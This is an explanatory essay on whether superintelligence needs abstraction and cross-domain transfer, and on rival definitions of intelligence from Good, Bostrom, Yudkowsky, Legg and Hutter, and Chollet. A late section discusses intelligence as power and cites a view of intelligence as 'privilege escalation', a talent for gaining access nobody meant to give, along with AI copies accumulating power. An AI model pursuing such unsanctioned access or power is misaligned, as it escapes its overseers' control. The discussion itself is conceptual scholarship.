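# Whether superintelligence requires abstraction and transfer between domains, and how intelligence is defined

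## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Superintelligence usually means an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The idea dates from the 1960s, and most of the debate about it has concerned machines. Part of that debate is about how such an intellect would have to work internally. Much of what people can do depends on forming a general idea in one field and using it in another. A superintelligence would plausibly do this better than people do, but a machine might become superintelligent in some other way, and might lack kinds of understanding that any adult has.

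A modern chess engine beats every human player but can do nothing else. It could not find its way to city hall, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) remark in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. An encyclopaedia-style article on GreaterWrong, *General intelligence*, includes an example of the opposite kind of ability from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI. Bees make hives and beavers make dams by instinct. People did not evolve an instinct for either, but a person who has watched both can picture an enormous dam with a honeycomb inside to strengthen it.

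### Domain, abstraction, transfer, understanding

A domain is a set of problems that share rules and subject matter, such as chess, protein structure or contract law. Yudkowsky's *Superintelligent* uses the word to mean simply a class of problems. The boundaries between domains are partly a matter of choice, and drawing them more finely or coarsely changes how many domains a system has mastered.

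An abstraction is a representation that keeps what many cases have in common and drops the rest, so that it applies to new cases too. For example, the honeycomb pattern in the dam keeps the arrangement of the cell walls and leaves out the wax, the honey and the size of the cells, so it can be built in concrete.

Transfer is better or faster performance in one domain because of learning in another. It is near when the two domains are alike and far when they are not. Someone who learned to drive in a blue car needs no practice to drive a red one, which is about as near as transfer gets. At the other extreme, skill at tic-tac-toe has no obvious benefit for sorting pictures of cats, or the reverse. Both examples come from GreaterWrong, which places serious disagreements somewhere between them. Surface likeness is a poor guide to these middle cases. Steering a ship and working an anvil would look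 unrelated to an ancient Greek who knew nothing about the brain, though both require the same rapid correction of movement. The Greek would also notice that learning the spear does not teach a soldier to use the sword and shield. Two skills can use the same mechanisms in the brain even when practice at one does little to improve the other.

Understanding here means having a representation that supports correct prediction and action in new cases, whether or not the system is conscious. AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, chose strong moves in positions it had never seen, so in this sense it understood Go positions. But it had no representation of Lee as a person, which shows that a system can understand one domain very well and a related one not at all. An example on GreaterWrong is a prank phone call. Waking Lee in the night would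 have improved AlphaGo's chances the next day, but AlphaGo could plan only within the legal moves of the game. To think of the call, a system would need to know about phones, people and how broken sleep affects them, and knowing about phones alone would not help.

### How much breadth the word "superintelligence" contains

The idea of superintelligence goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined such a machine as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could design better machines than people can. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word "superintelligence" its current sense. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best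 human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, defined it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...".

Let *s(d)* be how well a system performs in domain *d*, and *h(d)* how well the best person performs there. Good's definition requires *s(d)* to be far above *h(d)* for every *d*, and Bostrom's requires this for virtually every *d* that anyone cares about. Both definitions require breadth, and both set a standard higher than any one person's abilities, since the best chess player, the best surgeon and the best diplomat are different people.

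Bostrom's qualifications are justified. Nobody can far surpass a competent adult at tic-tac-toe, because correct play by both sides always ends in a draw. Yudkowsky therefore requires a superintelligence to be, in each cognitive domain, either better than all humans by a significant margin or optimal, meaning that no better play is possible. There are also problems where generality doesn't help. Suppose someone picks a long random string and publishes only its hash, a value computed from the string that nobody can feasibly reverse. A trivial program with the string stored inside it can output the string, but, as GreaterWrong points out, the most general intellect in the universe could not do so without inspecting or tricking the program.

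*s(d)* and *h(d)* measure only performance, not how it is produced. Bostrom said explicitly in 1998 that the definition leaves open whether the intellect is a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and whether it has experiences. Neither Good's definition nor Bostrom's therefore requires abstraction or transfer. A superintelligence would need them only if no workable system could reach that level of performance without them.

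Some recent uses of "superintelligence" don't require breadth. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes plans for "domain specific" superintelligences at Microsoft AI, which Mustafa Suleyman heads. Its leading example is "medical superintelligence". Suleyman contrasts these systems with one meant to beat all humans at all tasks, and expects the narrower kind to be easier to contain. The essay also uses the word in the older sense, for AI that goes far beyond human performance at everything. Microsoft AI was still using the narrow sense in October 2026, when it announced new results in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

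Those results concern MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), it simulates a panel of clinicians who decide what to ask the patient, which tests to order and how to revise their hypotheses as answers come in, and the researchers tried it on more than 300 unusual and confusing cases. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reports in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that the system was correct in 83% of cases, against 36% for general doctors who worked alone with reference materials. Cases this hard normally go to specialists or teams, and neither took part, so the comparison doesn't show whether the system beats the best people even in its own domain.

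The system may also be less narrow than "domain specific" suggests, since that term describes only the job it does. Сизов reports that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and the best scores came with OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The system learned from material that covers far more than medicine, and we cannot tell from the published scores how much of its diagnostic skill depends on that wider learning. A truly narrow superhuman system, with little or no ability outside its domain, would be more like the chess engine.

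### Three questions in one

Whether superintelligence requires abstraction and transfer is really three questions, and people who think they disagree about all of it may disagree about only one:

- Is breadth part of what "superintelligence" means?
- Must a broad system carry learning from one domain to another?
- Must whatever carries the learning across be an abstraction?

The question of meaning is the easiest, because stating which sense of "superintelligence" one intends settles it. Good's and Bostrom's definitions require breadth. The term "medical superintelligence" does not, and such a system could in principle exist without any transfer to domains outside medicine. The choice of definition doesn't imply anything about what machines can do.

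Whether breadth needs transfer is a question of fact, and a system could conceivably have breadth without transfer in at least two ways. It could be a collection of specialists, each of which learns its own domain. In 1998 Bostrom refused to count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences, because they are not intellects and do badly in many fields (for example, nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community). But his 2014 book has a category for something similar. Leo and Pablo, in *Collective superintelligence*, summarise it as a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. Under this summary, the members need not learn from one another. Alternatively, the system could have a single learning procedure that is good enough to master any domain from scratch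 but carries nothing over from one domain to the next. It would learn to use both spear and sword easily, but learning one would not help it learn the other.

The prank call example is a problem for the collection of specialists. Somebody has to combine knowledge of telephones, sleep and Go to come up with the plan, and a phone expert and a Go expert who share no common terms will not find it. This is an argument for combining knowledge, which is close to transfer but not quite the same. A second problem arises if "domains of interest" includes fields that do not exist yet. A fixed set of specialists will then fall short as soon as a new field appears, unless something can produce new specialists quickly.

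Human history looks like evidence on the other side. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points to the peregrine falcon, which dives at 240 miles an hour, and the sperm whale, which dives miles below the surface. People have flown faster and dived deeper than either in machines they designed, without any instinct for flying or diving. This is good evidence that a versatile mind can produce breadth, but weaker evidence that nothing else can, because it comes from one species and "versatility" might mean transfer or a talent for learning each new thing from scratch.

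Whether transfer needs abstraction depends a good deal on how different the two situations are. A driver can switch from a blue car to a red one just because they look alike, without any general concept of a car. Habits can transfer too. A child who learns to sit still for three hours at chess may do better in a long algebra exam without applying any idea about chess to the algebra. One could call the habit a thin sort of abstraction, but that would make the claim that transfer needs abstraction true by definition, and so uninteresting. The case for abstraction is stronger in far transfer, where the situations are very different. Beehives and dams share almost nothing on the surface, so a person who applies knowledge of one to the other must be using a similarity that doesn't depend on surface features, which is very nearly what an abstraction is.

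### Choosing between definitions

The definition of "intelligence" is less settled than that of "superintelligence". The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected about 70 definitions, and their own is based on success across many environments. Yudkowsky, on the website Read the Sequences, treats intelligence as a process that hits very small targets in a large space of possibilities. The AI researcher François Chollet defines it as how efficiently a system learns new skills. The choice of definition can settle this report's question in advance. A superintelligence that cannot cope with novelty is close to a contradiction if intelligence is skill at learning new things, but would only be surprising if intelligence is the power to bring about preferred outcomes.

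Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares definitions using four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that a definition of this sort is more or less satisfactory rather than simply right or wrong. It should be similar to the everyday concept it replaces, exact, fruitful for science, and simple. For example, Chen notes that defining intelligence as the time a person takes to run 100 metres would be exact but would fail on similarity. Some loss of similarity is acceptable when science gains by it. The old word "fish" included whales and seals, and zoologists found a concept that excluded them more useful.

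Carnap's own problem was probability. Scholars were attacking one another's definitions, but some meant the degree to which evidence confirms a claim and others meant the frequency of an event in the long run. No wider concept covered both. "Superintelligence" now has a similar split, between the all-round sense and the domain-bound one. The domain-bound sense is more exact, since one can run the test and count the correct diagnoses. The all-round sense is closer to what people have meant since Good, but it depends on breadth, and Chen warns that a definition that relies heavily on words like "broad" may be imprecise. "Understand" has drawn the same criticism, which is a reason to define it in terms of prediction and action in new cases.

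### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Some philosophers think the problem goes beyond wording. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and deny that this capacity reduces to a single amount. To get one number, they argue, one would have to list the types of task, weight them, score the system on each and combine the scores. A system might score 3.56 under one such model and get a very different score under another that is just as plausible. People do badly on many tasks that could be on the list, such as sensing electric fields in water or calculating a hundred digits of pi in their heads. The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term "savant systems" for AI that far exceeds people at some things and falls well short of them at others, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to continue to fit that description.

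People who do well in one mental task tend to do well in others. The psychologist Charles Spearman found a correlation of 0.67 between students' marks in French and in English and, as GreaterWrong reports it, a correlation of 0.88 between the French marks and a central factor drawn from all the tests. These correlations describe differences among people and need not hold for machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, yet no one takes that as proof of human-level general intelligence. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), argues that adequate methods for measuring machine cognition do not yet exist.

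The objection is weaker against "superintelligence" than against "intelligence". If *s(d)* is above *h(d)* in every domain, the system scores higher however the domains are weighted, so no single scale is necessary. Weights start to matter when a system leads in some domains and trails in others, as a savant system does. Deciding whether its failures are few enough or minor enough for "virtually all" to hold then requires a principle for which domains count and how much. Legg and Hutter's measure has such a principle, which is to give simpler environments more weight.

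## Intelligence defined as the power to reach goals across many problems

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, gave a formula for intelligence, and Yudkowsky proposed another measure a year later. Both treat intelligence as success in reaching goals, and neither makes abstraction or transfer part of the definition. Yudkowsky's measure gives a system a lower score if it uses a great deal of time or computing power to get its results, while Legg and Hutter's formula does not. This difference matters because the usual argument for abstraction is that it saves effort.

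### Optimisation power in bits

Yudkowsky's measure, optimisation power, needs a ranking of the possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them. It also needs a baseline, meaning how likely each outcome would be if nobody were trying to bring anything about. The simplest baseline treats all outcomes as equally likely. One then counts the outcomes that are at least as good, by the agent's own ranking, as the one it achieved, divides by the total number, and takes minus the logarithm to base 2:

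optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one achieved ÷ all outcomes)

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes and the agent gets its fourth choice. Four outcomes are at least that good, so the share is 4/1,024, or 1/256. Since 256 is 2 to the eighth power, the agent has exerted 8 bits of optimisation power. Someone picking at random would need 256 tries on average to do as well. Getting its first choice would have counted as 10 bits, the most possible here, and getting the outcome it ranked 512th would have counted as 1. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved.

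Because the measure uses each agent's own ranking, it can compare agents that want different things. A chess player who is trying to lose scores bits for losing. But if 30 coin flips give a jumbled sequence, one could always suppose that a mind wanted exactly that sequence, and credit it with 30 bits. Yudkowsky answers that a supposed goal counts only if stating it makes the whole description of events shorter. His follow-up essay, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, gives a very low probability to the idea that a lottery wanted six particular numbers to win. By contrast, "It is trying to checkmate the opponent" is a short statement that predicts how thousands of games will end.

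Bits measure how small a target is, which is different from how hard it is to hit. A reader named Toby gave the example of a program that must output ten million binary digits with no two neighbours alike. Only two strings qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code achieve it. Producing ten million digits that play as a pleasant song is much harder but counts as fewer bits, because far more strings qualify. Yudkowsky replied that the first task is harder for a blind search. It looks easy to people because they see a rule that solves it. That rule ("alternate") is a small abstraction, since it ignores everything about the string except the previous digit and works at any length.

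### Why "cross-domain" and "efficient"

Yudkowsky requires intelligence to be cross-domain, so he does not equate it with a number of bits of optimisation power. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had enormous optimisation power over chess positions and none over anything else. Legg and Hutter point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. Yudkowsky imagines a contest in which Kasparov may win by any means, including kicking the computer off the table. The kick takes far less optimisation than beating Deep Blue at chess, but Deep Blue could neither foresee it nor defend against it, because it falls outside the domain of chess. Yudkowsky does not require success in every possible universe, which the no-free-lunch theorems rule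 out, and he describes the human range as fairly simple processes in orderly, law-governed universes.

Natural selection has the opposite failing. It works across domains, having produced the instincts of both the bee and the beaver, but it works by trial and error. Animals with slightly different genes live, breed and die, and the better designs slowly become common. Yudkowsky did not want a definition that made this process look as intelligent as people. He argues that human engineers given 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would produce things overwhelmingly superior to biology. He therefore added efficiency as a second requirement, making the full definition "efficient cross-domain optimization".

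Yudkowsky uses abstraction to explain how people are efficient. He cites the biologist Cynthia Kenyon's remark that one graduate student can achieve in an hour what a billion years of evolution could not. He says the student does not run quadrillions of experiments in imagination, but "abstracts over the search space". *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* gives an example of what this might mean, in which designs get steadily better in one direction, like a smooth slope. Natural selection moves along the slope by making small variations and testing each one. A person can work out how steep the slope is and how fast the steepness is changing, then jump ahead without building the designs in between.

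Yudkowsky thus uses abstraction to explain efficiency, but his definition of intelligence doesn't include it. A system that used few resources to reach its goals across many domains by some other means would be just as intelligent by this standard. One candidate is a system with its answers stored in advance. A machine that looks up the best move for each chess position hardly computes anything during a game. Whether that makes it efficient depends on whether the work of filling the table is counted too. Yudkowsky suggests that one might also count the optimisation that went into making a system, which would include that work. Deep Blue's programmers only had to build it once, although the machine had to search for good moves afresh in every game.

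The contrast between the student and natural selection makes it plausible that efficiency across many domains needs abstraction. But it compares only two cases, which differ in more than abstraction, since the student also has a goal, a memory and a library. Natural selection is also not wholly blind, because sexual reproduction and variable mutation rates are evolved ways of searching faster.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

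Legg and Hutter start from the informal idea that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and formalize each part mathematically. In their model, the environment repeatedly sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, earning a dollar if it is right and nothing otherwise. If the coins are fair, the agent should always guess one head, but if they turn out to be biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess.

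Their measure, universal intelligence, is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
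- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, namely the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some fixed general-purpose computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. It halves with every extra bit of complexity.
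- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The environments must have unequal weights, because equal positive weights on infinitely many environments would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter chose to give simple environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone answers 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but a grader would mark 58 wrong. If simple environments count for more, an agent that expects simple patterns will do well on average.

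Legg and Hutter weight environments only by complexity, measured as the length of the description, and not by difficulty. An environment might take a very long program to describe and still give the full reward whatever the agent does. They leave difficulty out because Occam's razor concerns how complicated a hypothesis about the world is, not how hard it is to act well if the hypothesis is true.

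They then rank a few agents. Deep Blue scores very low because chess has a small weight, since its rules take many bits to describe, and the machine fails nearly everywhere else. It is beaten by a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, takes that action 90 percent of the time and acts at random otherwise. This learner still fails in an environment that rewards an agent only for doing something different from last time, because it does not remember its last action. An agent whose table covers the last two steps succeeds there, and one that also looks two steps ahead will give up a small immediate reward for a larger one later, as a child does by climbing a slide. Each of these learners generalises the one before it and scores higher.

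### A toy calculation

For example, three environments of complexity 2, 4 and 8 have weights of 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256.

| Agent | K = 2 (weight 0.25) | K = 4 (weight 0.0625) | K = 8 (weight 0.0039) | Universal intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in the simplest environment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| Specialist in the most complex environment | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.004 |

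The specialist in the simplest environment beats the generalist, even though the measure is meant to capture generality. The generalist would have to score about 0.79 everywhere to draw level. But no environment can contribute more than its weight, so this specialist can improve only by learning other environments. A specialist in anything complicated has a very low maximum score. If chess took 1,000 bits to describe, perfect play would add only about 10⁻³⁰¹. The formula therefore rewards breadth, especially across simple environments.

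Legg and Hutter note that short programs contribute by far the most to the sum, so simple environments largely determine the score. The measure therefore fits poorly with superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, because an agent could far surpass every lawyer and biologist in complex domains such as contract law and protein structure and barely raise its score. Legg and Hutter also wonder whether people would score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses.

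Even so, Alexander (2019) proves in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* that any measure of this kind needs breadth. If an agent does well in an environment with no randomness, a second agent can earn exactly the same reward by replaying the first agent's actions and ignoring everything it observes. Success in one fixed environment is therefore no evidence of understanding, and a variety of environments is needed to tell the two agents apart.

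The formula does not include transfer. V(π, μ) is the reward an agent can expect when it begins in μ with no history, so nothing it learns in one environment can help it in another. Legg and Hutter discuss a possible practical test that runs through environments from the simplest upwards, and they want the tester to reset the agent each time. Otherwise the agent could "cheat" by learning how the tester lists the environments.

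An agent could still benefit from transfer within a single environment, because an environment can be as large as a simulated city. If the city rewarded chess in the first year and legal advice in the second, an agent that applied something useful from chess to law would collect more reward than one that did not. The formula would count the extra reward regardless of where it came from, so an agent that simply learned law very quickly would get the same credit.

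### Dependence on the reference machine

K(μ) depends on the computer that runs the programs. An environment may need a long program on one machine and a short one on another, just as some tasks need more code in one programming language than in another. Legg and Hutter knew this and relied partly on a theorem that any general-purpose computer can imitate any other using a fixed translation program, so changing the machine changes K by at most a constant number of bits.

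A constant number of bits can change scores substantially because each added bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. In the toy case, suppose the first environment has a complexity of 8 on a second machine and the third has a complexity of 2. The generalist still scores 0.19, but the specialist that scored 0.25 now scores 0.004, so their ranking reverses even though neither agent has changed.

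Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that an agent's score can depend almost entirely on the choice of reference machine. They considered AIXI, an idealised agent that gets the highest possible score on the machine it is designed for. Suppose AIXI's first action is *a*, and a different reference machine gives 99.9 percent of the total weight to an environment where *a* leads to zero reward for ever and any other first action leads to full reward for ever. On that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with another action scores at least 0.999, whatever it does afterwards. By a similar construction, any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, can get arbitrarily close to the top score on some machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

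*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's thesis, explains that a bad choice of machine makes a predictor commit only a fixed number of extra mistakes, after which it does as well as it would have otherwise. An agent may never recover from a bad start, because one action can permanently rule out later opportunities. An agent that wrongly expects disaster from trying something new will also avoid trying it, and so will not discover its error.

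An obvious objection is that these machines are rigged and that a natural one should be used instead. Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but nobody has found a definition of "natural" that settles the matter. One attempt looked for a long-run balance among all machines, based on how easily each imitates the others, but no such balance exists. Another proposal accepts only machines with a short translation program to and from some standard machine, but someone still has to choose that standard machine.

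Legg and Joel Veness gave a more practical reply in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They picked a very simple reference machine, generated random programs on it to serve as environments, and tested several learning agents. The agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher, and small changes to the machine made no qualitative difference to the results. This was the first machine they tried, which is some evidence that sensible results do not depend on a lucky choice of machine. The test is weaker evidence about hard comparisons, such as between a savant system and a person, where two reasonable reference machines might well produce different rankings.

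A system that beats people in every domain on a finite list of human domains wins however those domains are weighted. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent can beat another in every computable environment, so comparing agents across all of them requires weights. For any two agents that ever act differently, there is an environment that gives reward forever if the agent does what the first would do where they differ, and no reward if it does what the second would do. Even a superintelligence therefore does worse than a beetle in some environment. Bostrom's phrase "domains of interest" matters because it excludes environments whose only feature is that they reward what a beetle would do.

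Alexander proposes treating each environment as a voter that votes for the agent that earned more reward in it. A voting rule then decides which agent is more intelligent. If there are finitely many voters, Kenneth Arrow's theorem implies that any rule meeting two modest fairness conditions makes a single environment the dictator. If there are infinitely many, fair rules without a dictator exist, but mathematicians can prove that nobody can write one down. The approach is useful for proving general facts about intelligence, but it doesn't help determine which of two machines is smarter.

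### Uncomputability and look-up tables

No program can calculate K(μ) for every environment, so nobody can work out an agent's exact score. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not also be a test. They compare intelligence with randomness. A sequence is random, roughly, if it has no pattern, and no finite set of tests can check for every pattern. If one defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a highly regular sequence that passed them all. They argue for keeping the strong definition and improving the tests. Legg and Veness's sampling method is one such test. Another option is to replace K with a computable measure that also counts the program's running time. Yudkowsky's measure has the same limitation, and he concedes that nobody can work out the exact optimisation power behind any real-world result.

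The philosopher Ned Block raised a more searching objection. He described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. It would behave intelligently without doing anything that anyone would call thinking. A result from Leike and Hutter supports the example to some extent. They use a version of the measure that gives little weight to distant rewards, and show that a table of the best agent's actions can score as close to the maximum as one likes if it covers enough of the first steps.

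Legg and Hutter answer that they "simply do not care". If a table really let an agent succeed in a huge range of environments, the agent would have the amazing ability they set out to measure. They say the same about understanding. Their formula already counts any understanding that affects performance, and they doubt that the word means anything otherwise. This is close to the sense of "understanding" used here, which is correct prediction and action in new cases, except that a table covering every case leaves no new cases.

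Such a table would be too large to build. If an agent can receive ten different signals at each step, a table that covers 100 steps needs more than 10¹⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Legg and Hutter's definition therefore allows for success across many environments without any abstraction, but no real machine could achieve it with a table. The computer scientist David Dowe has argued that a test of intelligence should require a machine to show a compressed representation of its subject as well as good answers, which would exclude the table. That requirement would make something like abstraction necessary by definition, so a machine's success could no longer be evidence about whether superintelligence requires abstraction.

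### How to count resources

Ruling out the table because of its size is an appeal to efficiency, which Legg and Hutter deliberately left out of their definition. They call limits on resources in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". The limits are superfluous if every real agent has them anyway, and wrong if some new kind of computer could remove them, because it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. People also don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources an agent uses. A rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

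Legg and Hutter's measure favours quick learners, because an agent that learns by trial and error in the environment loses reward while it does so. Natural selection's method would therefore score poorly. But an agent that calculated a trillion possibilities before each move would lose no reward, because the environment doesn't change until the agent acts. By this measure, an agent with enough computing power to do without abstraction is as intelligent as any other that gets the same rewards, whereas Yudkowsky would rate it much lower.

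How much lower is hard to say. Yudkowsky first suggested dividing optimisation power by the resources used. The economist Robin Hanson objected that this made little sense and recommended a production function, which gives a system's output on a task as a function of all its inputs and features. One can then ask how much the output rises when one input rises and the rest stay fixed. Intelligence would be one feature among several, and it would be hard to separate from the others.

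In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* Yudkowsky largely accepts the criticism of his division and gives a case where it fails. One mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion calculations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion calculations, but an 80-bit result is about a trillion times rarer than a 40-bit one. The second mind therefore got far more from its second trillion calculations than blind search could have, and is probably much better designed.

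Yudkowsky doubted that economics solves the problem. Production functions suit inputs and outputs that come in interchangeable units, such as tonnes of steel. If someone draws on a thousand memories to write an essay, neither the memories nor the essay has an obvious unit. Economists can often use market prices instead, but people have to set those prices, and a society with stupid investors will have stupid prices. Economists therefore could not use prices to measure how smart the economy itself was. Yudkowsky settled for a partial ordering, in which the more intelligent of two systems with the same resources is the one that does better. The ordering may not rank two systems when one uses more resources and also gets better results, a situation that will be common in comparisons between people and machines.

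### Intelligence and power

Hanson's second objection was that wealth and power also allow people to reach unlikely goals. A fool who learns the password to an enormous forgotten bank account can then bring about many things that Einstein could not, without having become any cleverer.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel revived the objection in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (May 2026). Patel had told someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel adds that the same definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. He thinks that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate, and that skill with abstract ideas contributes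 little to it, since physicists do not run the world. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain gained an empire partly because it had many people like him.

This is a good objection to the informal definition people use in conversation, but a weaker one to Legg and Hutter's formula. The formula separates the agent from the environment and compares agents by putting each of them into the same environments. Stalin's secret police, party and army belong to the environment. Comparing Stalin with Trevithick this way would mean putting each man in charge of the Soviet Union, in the workshop, and in a great many other situations. Stalin might do well in some of them, but his actual career is only one environment, and Trevithick never entered it. Yudkowsky's partial ordering has the same effect because it compares only systems with equal resources.

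Intelligence could also be defined as the ability to gain power, rather than the power one already has. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, a discussion on GreaterWrong, considers a version of this definition in which intelligence is a talent for getting access that nobody meant to give. One participant objects that people who already have assets can grow them much more easily. A dull investor with a billion dollars may gain more in a year than a brilliant one with a thousand, so the rate at which someone gains power mostly reflects the power they started with. The same participant suspects that a large enough advantage in intelligence could still produce sudden jumps in power, for instance through a new technology.

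It is harder to say what belongs to the agent when the agent is an AI system, because the system can run as thousands of copies, which might be part of the agent or a resource like Stalin's army. A reader who replied to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum thinks this weakens the comparison with people. Among humans, scientific understanding and the ability to direct others usually belong to different people, who have to cooperate. The reader expects that an AI with the right training could combine a great physicist's abstract understanding with a politician's feel for people, and could work alongside thousands of copies of itself. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commercial competition, without any single AI outthinking the rest of the world.

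## Intelligence defined as the ability to learn new skills

Chollet thinks it matters a great deal how a system acquired its abilities, whereas this makes no difference under the goal-reaching definitions. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a task, either by building in knowledge about it or by training the system on enough examples. High skill may therefore reflect the developers' effort and budget more than the system's intelligence. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns, which makes a form of transfer part of the definition.

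### Skill that developers can buy

ARC Prize, the organisation that runs Chollet's tests for AI systems, warns that when a system has unlimited built-in knowledge or training data, its skill no longer shows how well it generalises. The same problem can arise when testing people. On a test that used only sentences from a Hungarian phrasebook, a tourist who had memorised the book would rank above a linguist who had spent one afternoon with a Hungarian speaker. The linguist would make plenty of mistakes, but she could put together a sentence that nobody had taught her.

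Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". In simplified form, the measure is:

intelligence = average over the tasks of [skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

- Priors are how much of a good solution the system already has before training begins.
- Experience is how much new and relevant information it receives during training. Being told the same thing twice adds nothing.
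- Generalisation difficulty is how far good performance on the test differs from the simplest behaviour that would fit the training examples. It is zero if that simplest behaviour already passes the test.

Suppose two systems learn to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, and both classify about 90 percent of new photographs correctly. The first trained on ten labelled photographs and the second on ten thousand. If each has priors worth ten photographs, and skill and generalisation difficulty are set to 1 for simplicity, the first system scores 1/(10 + 10), or 0.05, and the second scores 1/(10 + 10,000), or about 0.0001. By Chollet's measure, the first is about 500 times as intelligent, though the two are equally skilled. The true gap would be wider, because ten thousand photographs will include a close match for most of the mushrooms in the test, which lowers the generalisation difficulty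 for the second system.

Now suppose the developers of the first system had loaded it with a field guide equivalent to ten thousand photographs. Its priors and experience would then total 10,010 photographs, the same as the second system's, so it would no longer have a lead.

Chollet measures all three quantities by the lengths of computer programs, much as Legg and Hutter measure complexity, so nobody can calculate them exactly. *Towards A Measure Of General Machine Intelligence* (2021) proposed a computable substitute, the g-index. Chollet's formula also has no term for computing power. A system that needed a trillion calculations for each photograph would score as well as one that needed a thousand, although Yudkowsky's standard of efficiency would rate the second higher.

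### How far transfer is part of the definition

Chollet's measure of intelligence multiplies its other terms by generalisation difficulty, so a system gets no credit for a task where that difficulty is zero, however well it performs. Applying what was learned from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones is therefore part of Chollet's definition of intelligence. Under the definitions of Yudkowsky and of Legg and Hutter, it is at most one way of becoming intelligent.

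Under Chollet's definition, a system scores higher when it applies what it has learned to a more distant domain. If someone trained a system only on chess and then tested it on contract law, the simplest behaviour that fits the chess lessons would be useless for drafting a contract, so the generalisation difficulty would be close to its maximum and any success would raise the score a lot. But the definition does not require far transfer. A learner whose training with the spear did not help it learn the sword could still score well if it needed only a few lessons in each and could generalise from those lessons to new fights.

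ARC Prize wants a system to adapt to problems that its developers did not anticipate. Whether this counts as transfer between domains depends on where one draws the boundaries. Transfer is necessary by definition if each such problem is its own domain, but not if a domain is broad enough to include, for example, all sword fights.

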